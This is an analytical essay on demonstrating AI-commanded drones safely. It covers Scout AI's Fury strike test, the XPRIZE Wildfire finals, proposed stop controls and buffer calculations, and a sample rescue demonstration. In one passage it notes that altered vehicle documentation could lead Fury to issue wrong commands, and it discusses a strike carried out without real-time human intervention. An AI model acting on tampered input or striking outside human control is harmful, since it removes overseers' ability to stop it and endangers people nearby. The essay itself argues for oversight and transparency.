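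Guests at a company's invitation-only demonstration would notice a crash, but the company can still practise the task beforehand and not disclose earlier attempts. For example, nobody has published the number of attempts behind the Scaleout test at Karlskoga. Judges can make practice less useful by hiding the target and adding decoys.

Moving spectators closer puts them in more danger and doesn't add much evidence of what the drone can do. Finding a mannequin near a crowd takes hardly more skill than finding it on an empty range while the crowd watches on a screen. The main reasons to fly near people are to learn whether staff can keep the crowd out of the way and whether a crowd confuses the cameras or the radio. Organisers who don't need to know these things should fly on an empty range and show the flight on a screen.

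### Scout AI's Fury

In February 2026, Scout AI released a video of Fury, its software for commanding several vehicles in ordinary language. Scout AI (2026) says the demonstration took place in central California with one ground vehicle and several drones, and involved no scripted control or manual operation. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a closed test in the same region in which a drone destroyed an unarmed truck. The two accounts most likely describe the same event.

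According to *An AI brain to control an army of robots*, the company demonstrated the strike with commands like "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation". Together, the accounts give this sequence:

1. A commander enters the goal, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters writes a plan.
2. The commander approves the plan.
3. The large model gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language. Smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters each, run on the ground vehicle and the drones and issue commands to the software that drives or flies them.
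4. The ground vehicle drives to a waypoint and launches the drones.
5. When a drone identifies the truck, Fury redirects the other vehicles.
6. One drone receives clearance from the software and detonates an explosive charge as it hits the truck.
7. Fury reports the damage.

Memory is one reason to divide the work between large and small models. With parameters compressed to half a byte each, a common choice, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 50 gigabytes, while a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 5 and fits much more easily on a vehicle's small computer. Fury also leaves each vehicle's flight controller unchanged. It reads the vehicle's documentation and writes commands in the format the vehicle already accepts.

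Scout AI says that the commander approves the plan before Fury acts on it, and that Fury enforces limits on timing, priorities, mission phases and "operational authorities". According to Jacobs, the company claims to follow US defence protocols and the Geneva Conventions, and its technology chief, Collin Otis, says the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement.

The company also says that it kept a human operator "in the loop for supervision", a phrase that confuses approval with supervision. Jacobs writes that the strike happened "without real-time human intervention". Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan and then watched, without making a separate decision about the strike. Press coverage makes the person's role even harder to follow. NextGenDefense writes that Fury verifies mission plans before assigning roles, but doesn't mention in that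 passage that a commander approves them.

Scout AI's announcement doesn't describe a constraint checker separate from Fury, though the company may have one.

Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, supports using AI in defence because he thinks the United States needs it to stay competitive. But he doubts that anyone can easily verify that such models are reliable and secure. Jacobs notes that civilian models sometimes fail at much simpler tasks, such as online shopping. Newer models may shop better, but a higher average success rate doesn't verify that a model is reliable and secure. One security risk is that Fury learns how to command a vehicle from the vehicle's documentation, so an error in that documentation, or a deliberate change to it, could produce a wrong command.

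### What Scout AI's account leaves out

The sample order shows why the missing details matter. Suppose the airfield runs 1,500 metres from west to east. A point 500 metres east of its centre is still on the airfield, while a point 500 metres east of its eastern end is 750 metres further on. If there is only one blue truck for miles around, the software can find it under either reading, so the test doesn't show whether it interpreted the order correctly.

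Neither Scout AI's announcement nor Jacobs's article supplies the following information.

| Missing information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The number of earlier attempts, and how they failed | One success is consistent with a low success rate |
| Which other vehicles were nearby | Without similar trucks, the software had little chance to choose the wrong one |
| Whether a person approved the strike separately | The truck's surroundings could have changed after the commander approved the plan |
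| How far Fury changed the plan after approval | The commander's approval covered only the first version |
| Who could stop the drone, by what link and until when | The last chance to stop it may have been several seconds before impact |
| What the drones would have done without contact with the large model | The smaller models might have carried on alone |
| What the crew would have done if the charge had failed to explode | Somebody has to approach the drone afterwards |

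Scout AI and the range's safety staff may have had good answers to all of these questions. The company probably has the records, too. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that the company stores engineers' notes from field tests, synchronised with video and vehicle data, so counting the attempts shouldn't take long.

Without that information, readers tend to get a general claim based on a single event. For example, New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* introduces the video by describing Fury as software that carries out combat based on simple verbal orders. The video supports only the claim that Fury did this once. Jacobs adds that the company expected to need at least another year of development before deployment.

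### The XPRIZE Wildfire finals

XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, tested wildfire drones in the finals of a competition near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. The drones didn't take instructions in ordinary language, but the finals show what outsiders can learn when a company doesn't control the test.

XPRIZE (2026) required each system to detect and completely suppress a fire within 10 minutes of ignition, somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres, without disturbing decoy fires. The University of Bristol, which belonged to one of the teams, gives the area as 700 square kilometres in *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska*. Each trial lasted eight hours and included up to three fires, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). In *How to win an XPRIZE*, Mouallem, who watched the event as a reporter, describes the decoys as barbecues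 or campfires. Volunteers from the University of Alaska stood nearby to put out any fire the systems missed.

The defence company Anduril used a ground tower, aircraft with heat-sensing cameras and drones that drop fire-retardant balls. Its system failed to detect either of its first two fires. With less than two hours left, the judges said the company could withdraw, show only its suppression drones or try once more, and it chose to try again.

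Two misses reveal more about the system's reliability than two successes would have. If each attempt is independent, a system that detects 80% of fires will miss two in a row only 4% of the time, but one that detects half of them will still find two in a row 25% of the time. The misses may have had a single cause, such as a wrong setting, so they don't establish Anduril's usual detection rate. But they show that the system wasn't reliable that day, which a video of only the third attempt would not have revealed.

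Nobody won the $3.5 million grand prize described in XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*, but three teams received smaller awards.

| Team | Award | What XPRIZE credited | Known shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | $1.2 million, plus a $1 million detection bonus | Software linking detection to suppression; rapid, precise detection | Missed its first two fires |
| Dryad Networks | $800,000 | A complete sequence from sensors to suppression drones | Needed up to 12 minutes for detection and verification |
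| AURA Foresight | $500,000 | Detection within 10 minutes | XPRIZE doesn't credit it with suppressing a fire |

Dryad Networks' *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) reports that the system found and verified the target fire in "12 minutes or less". The upper end of that range exceeds the 10 minutes allowed for both finding the fire and putting it out. The company also says that its drone hit the fire with suppressant and that the system ignored the decoys. This is a good result for such a hard task, and it is easier to believe because judges were there.

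Judges don't guarantee that the public gets a full account, however. XPRIZE announced that Anduril had won a bonus for accurate detection, but the announcement doesn't mention the fires Anduril missed or give results for each fire. Mouallem reported the misses. XPRIZE also wouldn't tell him why another finalist, Wildfire Quest, withdrew hours before its trial.

The organisers also held a "VIP Day" during the finals for invited funders and officials. The guests saw a scaled-down version of the simulated fire, and one of Dryad's drones dropped water. This showed that the drone could fly and release its load, but not whether the whole system would find a hidden fire in time.

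XPRIZE limited the danger at its finals mainly by holding them at a remote site, which it says reduced hazards on the ground. A test range run by the University of Alaska managed the airspace. XPRIZE had also tested 13 teams in the field in late 2025 before choosing the finalists, according to PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026). Because the site was remote, the finals are not evidence that these drones are ready to fly beside a crowd.

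### Conditions for flying near people

Existing rules cover part of what a safe demonstration needs. The right-hand column of the table lists proposals that an organiser could adopt voluntarily or a landowner could require.

| Condition | Existing requirement | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted goals | No specific rule for goals given in words | A short published list; the software refuses anything else |
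| Inert payload | Part 107 bans hazardous cargo and dangerous drops; Europe's open category bans all drops | No releases near spectators, even of water |
| Buffer | Limits on flying over or close to people | A distance calculated from braking and falling |
| Independent stop | Under Part 107, the pilot must be able to redirect the drone | A separate radio and power supply, operated by someone outside the company's team |
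| Safety pilot | Part 107 requires a certificated remote pilot; Europe's specific category usually requires a named one | A pilot who watches the drone and has no other job |
| Rehearsed failures | European authorisations usually require emergency procedures | Practice of each failure with the same aircraft and software, before spectators arrive |
| Weather limits | Part 107 sets a minimum visibility | Written limits on wind, rain and light, based on the tests |
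| Outside review | The authority reviews flights that need a waiver or authorisation | A reviewer for every public flight, with the power to cancel it |
| Publication | No general duty to publish attempts | A public record of every attempt, including rehearsals |

The list of permitted goals should exclude following a moving person or approaching anyone. One named operator should type or select the goal, because a microphone near a crowd might pick up somebody else's words. The drone should also ignore any match outside the search area. If it is looking for a red jacket, for example, a spectator may well be wearing one.

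An inert payload can still kill someone. A one-kilogram bag of water dropped from 30 metres lands with about 290 joules of energy, nearly 20 times the 15-joule limit in one of the FAA's categories for flights over people. Dryad Networks says its suppression drone can carry 100 litres, or about 100 kilograms. Mouallem reports that the FAA didn't approve Wildfire Quest's original capsule, so the team switched to vacuum-sealed bags.

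The safety pilot needs working manual controls, and the proposed Part 108 would ban a joystick, so an American organiser should be careful about moving such a demonstration to that rule. Part 107 also suits it better because the drone stays in sight.

Regulators also have experience judging safety cases limited to one operator and one place. In February 2024, for example, the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma received permission to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight to inspect infrastructure on a ranch, according to the FAA. Its safety case relied on "shielding", which means flying close to structures or other obstacles that crewed aircraft avoid. An outside reviewer of a public demonstration could examine a similarly narrow case without certifying the language model for every possible use.

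The reviewer should also set the rules for trying again after a failure. In Alaska, a third attempt was reasonable because the site was remote and volunteers could put out the fire. Near spectators, an unexplained failure should end flying for the day. The company's sales staff should have no say in whether to fly again, because they may have important customers waiting.

### How far away spectators should stand

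The buffer has to leave room for the drone to brake at the edge of its search area and, if it doesn't, for the independent stop to cut the motors and the drone to fall:

buffer = braking distance + top ground speed × (cut-off delay + falling time) + position error

Suppose the software limits the drone to 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop. If it keeps going, the emergency stop cuts the motors.

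The speed in the second part of the formula should be the fastest that the aircraft can physically fly, because whatever made it leave the area may also have broken the software's 8 m/s limit. If it can reach 20 m/s through the air and has a 5 m/s tailwind, its ground speed is 25 m/s. A half-second delay and a fall of about 2.5 seconds carry it another 75 metres, ignoring air resistance. Adding 5 metres for an error in position gives

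12 + 75 + 5 = 92 metres

An organiser could round this up to 100 metres. The simple rule mentioned in connection with SORA, a buffer as wide as the flying height, would give 30 metres, which would not protect the crowd from this failure. Neither would the 41 metres that come from using the software's 8 m/s limit throughout.

The calculation assumes that the drone can't climb above 30 metres before the motors stop. The independent stop should therefore have its own height limit as well as a boundary, and the organiser should add distance to allow for any extra height the drone could gain during the delay. A drone with a parachute would need a different calculation because the wind could carry it as it falls.

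### Cost, secrecy and speed

Student teams can evidently meet some of these conditions, so a small company can probably afford them too. The Vertical Flight Society requires teams in its student aircraft competition to submit a safety and risk plan and proof of the pilot's certification before the fly-off. Cal State LA's *C-UASC 2026 Competition Rules* (2025) provide for a safety pilot and a pilot-in-charge, and the previous edition, *C-UASC Competition Rules* (2025), has a section on emergency plans.

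An outside reviewer and a large enough field could be hard to pay for. Several companies could share a range and a reviewer for a day. A company that still can't afford them can show its guests a live video from an empty site, which would be cheaper and safer than reducing the buffer between the drones and the guests. Companies should publish the number of attempts for videos as well as live demonstrations, since doing so costs almost nothing.

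The secrecy objection is stronger for military systems, because an opponent could exploit a detailed description of a failure. But a company that releases video of a successful strike has already made some of its results public, and it can also publish how many attempts failed without explaining how they failed. A reviewer with a security clearance could check the totals against the full record. If even the totals are too sensitive, the company can still release its video, but it shouldn't expect outsiders to accept claims about reliability.

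Civil developers have less reason to object. Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023), published by the FAA, describes an automated aircraft that took spoken commands from a pilot on board. It reports 18 test flights to six airports in Alaska and more than 66 flight hours. Readers can use such totals to put successes and failures in proportion, although the totals alone don't show how many commands went wrong.

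A company that publishes its failures will probably look worse than competitors who hide theirs, unless the event's host requires the same record from everyone. Hosts should also publish withdrawals, with a brief reason such as "safety", "equipment" or "business". Otherwise a team that expects to fail can avoid a bad result by withdrawing.

Otis told Uncrewed Systems that "in autonomy, iteration speed is everything." He was praising a tool for analysing test data, which he says shortens development without compromising safety. Engineers who test a new version every day do find faults sooner. These conditions would still allow daily tests on a closed range, because they apply only to flights near the public. The company would have to keep one version unchanged for the rehearsals and the demonstration, but its engineers could continue improving another.

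### A search demonstration at an open day

Suppose a mountain-rescue charity wants to show 200 visitors how a drone finds "the person in the red jacket near the car". The drone weighs 2 kilograms, carries only a camera and flies within the speed and height limits given above.

The charity first needs permission to fly, under Part 107 in the United States or probably in the specific category in Europe.

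A public demonstration also needs a large field. If the search area is 150 by 100 metres, about the size of two football pitches, and the buffer is 100 metres on every side, the whole site measures 350 by 300 metres. That is 10.5 hectares, or about 15 football pitches. Visitors stand behind a fence on one side and watch the drone's camera feed on a screen. Stewards keep the other three sides clear.

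Nobody is inside the fence during a flight, so mannequins stand in for the missing people. The test is less realistic because mannequins don't walk around, but a falling drone can't hit a volunteer.

Each of the 12 permitted goals pairs one of three jacket colours with one of four landmarks (a car, a tent, a hut or a boat). Before each flight, the reviewer draws a goal at random and arranges five mannequins while the drone's operators look away. If the goal is the red jacket near the car, the reviewer might put another red jacket near the tent and a blue one near the car. A drone that ignored the landmark would choose the wrong red jacket about half the time, and would have a 3% chance of getting five such searches right. On some flights, no mannequin should match the goal, so the correct answer is "nobody found".

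In the week before the open day, the team rehearses the search 20 times on the same site without visitors. It also switches off the radio link, blocks the satellite signal, simulates a low battery and stalls the planner, each on a separate flight. It tests the independent stop on the ground with the propellers removed, and again on the morning of the open day. Twenty searches without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 14%, so the buffer has to protect visitors even if the search goes wrong.

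On the day of the demonstration, the reviewer cancels the flights if wind or gusts exceed 5 m/s, the most the buffer calculation allows for. The drone doesn't fly in rain or after sunset. The operator approves the software's restatement of each goal, the safety pilot watches the aircraft, and a steward who doesn't work for the drone's manufacturer holds the stop control. If the drone picks the wrong mannequin, it stays at 30 metres and the operator ends the search. If the drone crosses the boundary, the steward cuts the motors and there are no more flights that day.

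The charity could also deliberately show visitors a failure. After the last search, the operator switches off the radio link, and the drone stops, waits and lands inside the search area. Many visitors would find this more reassuring than another successful search, and they would see how the drone responds to losing its link, which promotional videos rarely show.

Afterwards, the charity publishes one line for every search, counting from the moment the operator enters the goal. Each line gives the goal, the result, the time taken, the weather, the software version and anything a person did to help. An invented record might look like this:

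| Result | Rehearsals | Open day |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16 | 4 |
| Missed the matching mannequin | 2 | 0 |
| Chose the wrong mannequin | 1 | 0 |
| Safety pilot took over | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 4 |

Visitors who saw only the open day would see the drone succeed in all four searches. The full record shows that it succeeded in 20 of 24, and a rescue team considering buying one could ask about the four failures.
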